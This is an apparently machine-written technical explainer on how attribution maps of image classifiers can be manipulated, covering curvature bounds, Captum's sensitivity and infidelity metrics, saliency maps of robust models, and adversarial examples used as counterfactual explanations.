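"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tests attacks on six attribution methods using a VGG-16 network: gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. For each method, 100 ImageNet pictures were altered so that their attribution maps would match those of other randomly chosen pictures. The resulting maps closely resembled their targets, every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

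*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) overstates the two papers' results when it says they show that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large, including for Grad-CAM. Neither group tested Grad-CAM, and two maps that each add up to 1 can differ only by a limited amount.

### Why a small change can turn the gradient

For a smooth score S, a small input change δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of S. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient map is the same for every input, and an attack on the input cannot change the map.

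Ghorbani's group illustrated the effect of dimension with the model S = g(w·x), where g is a curved function of one number. Moving x by ε · sign(w) changes each entry of the gradient by the relative amount:

ε‖w‖₁ · g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

This grows with the number of inputs, as does the effect of FGSM on the loss. However, the relative change is the same for every entry, so a map scaled to add up to 1 doesn't change. The attacker can move the bright area only if different units in the model respond to different features, as in the max example.

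Dombrowski's group considered the surface formed by all inputs that give the same output as x. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who wants to keep the output must move along the surface, so the gradient's direction changes only if the surface bends. On a surface with curvature λ, moving a distance s turns the gradient by at most about λs radians. With λ = 10 and s = 0.1, the gradient turns by up to about 57 degrees.

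For networks that use softplus, they proved a bound. With h as the gradient scaled to length 1, and d(x, x′) as the distance between two inputs along the surface:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(x, x′) ≤ βC · d(x, x′)

λ_max is the largest curvature nearby, C depends on the weights, and β sets how sharply softplus bends at zero:

softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(βa)) / β

As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU, the surface gets sharp kinks and the bound becomes useless. The theorem shows only that low curvature protects the map. The experiments suggest that high curvature lets an attacker produce any map they like, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

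The bound also suggests a defence: computing the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with β around 1, while leaving the classifier unchanged. Lowering β restored the original maps of manipulated pictures, and attacks aimed at the smoothed maps worked less well. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of 10 to 50 noisy copies of the picture, gave similar protection but took more computation. But the softplus map describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction, so a user should at least check that both networks give the same answer.

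Saliency correctly measures the model's sensitivity at both pictures, and the maps differ because the model's gradient differs. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore don't conclude that saliency is broken. It is a mistake, though, to read a local derivative as a stable reason for the prediction.

A model's developer can also manipulate attribution maps without changing the images. *DiffGradCAM* describes training that preserves a model's accuracy while making its maps highlight meaningless areas such as the image border. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical explanation. If real data lie on a thin surface in the input space, the developer can keep the model's outputs on that surface and freely choose the model's derivatives in directions that leave the surface.

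### Measuring the change with sensitivity_max

Captum has a metric for how much a map changes near an input. It comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, who define max-sensitivity as a true maximum over a ball of radius r:

max-sensitivity = the maximum over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Captum's `sensitivity_max` estimates how much an attribution map can change when the input changes slightly. By default, it draws 10 random points from an L-infinity ball of radius 0.02 around the input, computes the map at each, and returns the largest change divided by the size of the original map. A result of 0.5 means that the largest change was half the size of the original map. The radius is in input units, so it equals about five brightness steps for images scaled from 0 to 1, and half that for the tutorial's images, which are scaled from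 −1 to 1. Unlike the attack by Ghorbani's group, the function doesn't check whether the predicted label stays the same.

Ten random points give only a lower bound on the maximum, and the bound can be very loose. Suppose the map of a picture with d input values changes only when the picture moves along one direction, to which every value contributes equally. If each value can change by at most r, an attacker who knows the direction can move the picture r√d along it. A uniformly random point typically moves only r/√3, because most of its changes cancel. For d = 3,072, the attacker gets √(3 × 3,072) = 96 times as far. The best of ten samples typically reaches about 2% of the maximum. The default of 200 samples in Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, reaches only about 3%.

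This is the worst case for sampling. If the map responds equally to movement in every direction, a single random point produces about 58% of the maximum change. Real networks are somewhere in between, and "Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" (Ghorbani et al.) shows that in practice a gradient search changes maps much more than random noise does. A high `sensitivity_max` is therefore good evidence that a map is unstable, but a low one doesn't show that the map would survive an attack.

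Captum's *Metrics* page also says that models with high explanation sensitivity are prone to adversarial attacks, and cites Ghorbani's paper. The paper instead shows that attackers can change attribution maps without changing the prediction. It also reports that the direction that changes the map most can be at right angles to the one that changes the prediction most.

The function accepts any perturbation, so it can also compare maps before and after an attack. With `fgsm`, `model`, `images` and `labels` from the earlier usage example, the code is:

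```python
from captum.attr import Saliency
from captum.metrics import sensitivity_max

def attack(x):
    return fgsm.perturb(x, epsilon=8/255, target=labels)

def noise(x):
    return (x + 8/255 * torch.randn_like(x).sign()).clamp(0, 1)

maps = Saliency(model).attribute
for change in (attack, noise):
    print(sensitivity_max(maps, images, perturb_func=change,
                          n_perturb_samples=1, target=labels).mean())
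```

Both maps should use the same `target`. If the attack changes the prediction from "truck" to "ship" and the tester compares the truck map before with the ship map after, the maps would probably differ even on the same picture. The noise is a control of the same size as the attack. Without it, a tester might conclude that FGSM caused a change that any perturbation of 8/255 would cause.

A low sensitivity isn't enough to make a map good. As Yeh and colleagues point out, a map that is the same for every input has a sensitivity of zero and explains nothing. They therefore pair the metric with infidelity, which Captum also implements. For a random change v to the input and a model score f, infidelity is the average of:

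(v·h(x) − (f(x) − f(x − v)))²

Infidelity is low if the attribution map predicts how the model's score responds to changes in the input. Yeh et al. found that moderate smoothing usually lowered both infidelity and sensitivity, so making a map more stable doesn't always make it less accurate.

### Maps from robust models

Adversarial training changes how saliency maps look. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the input gradient of the loss for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones, with no processing beyond clipping and rescaling the values for display. They judged this by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

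Etmann and colleagues put a number on the resemblance. Their alignment measure compares the picture x with the gradient of the predicted class's logit, g = ∇_x z:

alignment = |x·g| / ‖g‖₂

For a linear two-class model without a constant term, the alignment between an image x and its attribution map equals the L2 distance from x to the decision boundary. Robustness and alignment are therefore the same in this case, and the map looks more like the image the farther x is from the boundary.

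To test how far this holds for deep networks, they trained 16 MNIST models and fine-tuned a series of ImageNet models. They made the models robust by penalising large input gradients instead of training on attacked images, so the effect isn't limited to adversarial training. On ImageNet, models with higher median robustness had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness and then levelled off.

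Within a single ImageNet model, however, there was no visible correlation between how closely a map resembled its picture and how hard the prediction was to attack. A user therefore can't infer from a close resemblance that a particular prediction is robust. Etmann's group attributes the difference from MNIST, where the correlation was strong, to the ImageNet models being much less linear.

A map can also look sensible without being faithful, that is, without highlighting what the model actually uses. A map that copied the picture would have the highest possible alignment for any model, including one with random weights. Some real methods behave similarly. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes tests in which many gradient-based techniques still produced much the same maps after researchers randomised a network's weights. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*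 (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites the same tests as a reason why visual inspection is insufficient.

Numerical tests of faithfulness have their own problems. Most of them remove the pixels with the highest scores and measure how the prediction changes, as Captum's tutorial does with its truck image. The altered images are unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change for that reason alone. According to the 2025 survey, different metrics rank the same methods differently, and the deliberately absurd Fake-CAM method beat the best real ones on existing metrics.

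The plain gradient is a special case because it is, by definition, the model's local sensitivity. If an ordinary network's gradient map looks noisy, the map may accurately reflect the model's reliance on fragile patterns that people can't see. In that case, adversarial training produces a cleaner map by changing the model, so the robust model's map can't explain the original model's decisions.

More recent work finds that the benefit is real but uneven. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared networks on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. Adversarial training gave sparser maps that changed less under Gaussian noise, but some were still brittle. Also smoothing the network's internal feature maps made the saliency maps more coherent, and people in a user study rated the explanations as more sufficient and trustworthy. These ratings measure how convincing a map is, not whether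 it is correct. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that the gain may not extend beyond images, since robust features in other kinds of data needn't correspond to anything people perceive. In such fields, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

### Adversarial examples as counterfactual explanations

Meta AI presented Captum's robustness tools as a way to analyse "counterfactual examples" and so understand a model's decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation says what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 5,000 euros higher. To be useful, such an explanation usually has to meet several conditions:

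| Condition | FGSM or PGD on an ordinary image classifier | PGD with a large budget on a robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the other answer | Yes, if the attack succeeds | Yes, if the attack succeeds |
| The change is as small as possible | No, the attack may use the whole budget | No |
| Only a few things change | No, nearly every pixel may change | No, but the changes form visible shapes |
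| The altered input is realistic | No, the change looks like noise | Often |
| A person can understand the change | No | Often |

A successful adversarial example meets the first condition, and a targeted attack can answer a specific question, such as why the model chose "truck" rather than "ship". The attack accurately identifies changes to 3,072 values that would have produced "ship", but people can't learn from those changes what the model looks for in a ship.

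In the three-feature example, FGSM changes feature 3 by 0.1 with almost no effect. `MinParamPerturbation` can reduce the budget, but it doesn't leave out such changes. The problem is worse for a loan application, because a single epsilon would apply to income, age and number of children. The user would have to rescale the features, mask those that can't change and check that the result describes a possible person.

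The last column of the table is based on another experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, who ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. The resulting images still looked like noisy versions of the originals when the network was ordinary, but when it was robust, they took on visible features of another class and could often pass for members of it. Gradually blending the original into the attacked image gave a plausible transition between the two classes. PGD can therefore produce something close to a counterfactual explanation for robust image classifiers.

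These pictures help explain the model partly because the attack changes what people see too. If PGD changes a picture of a truck so that people also see a ship, the model's new answer is no longer an error, so the picture is not an adversarial example. The visible difference shows what the model associates with ships. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same effect in some of their attacked pictures.
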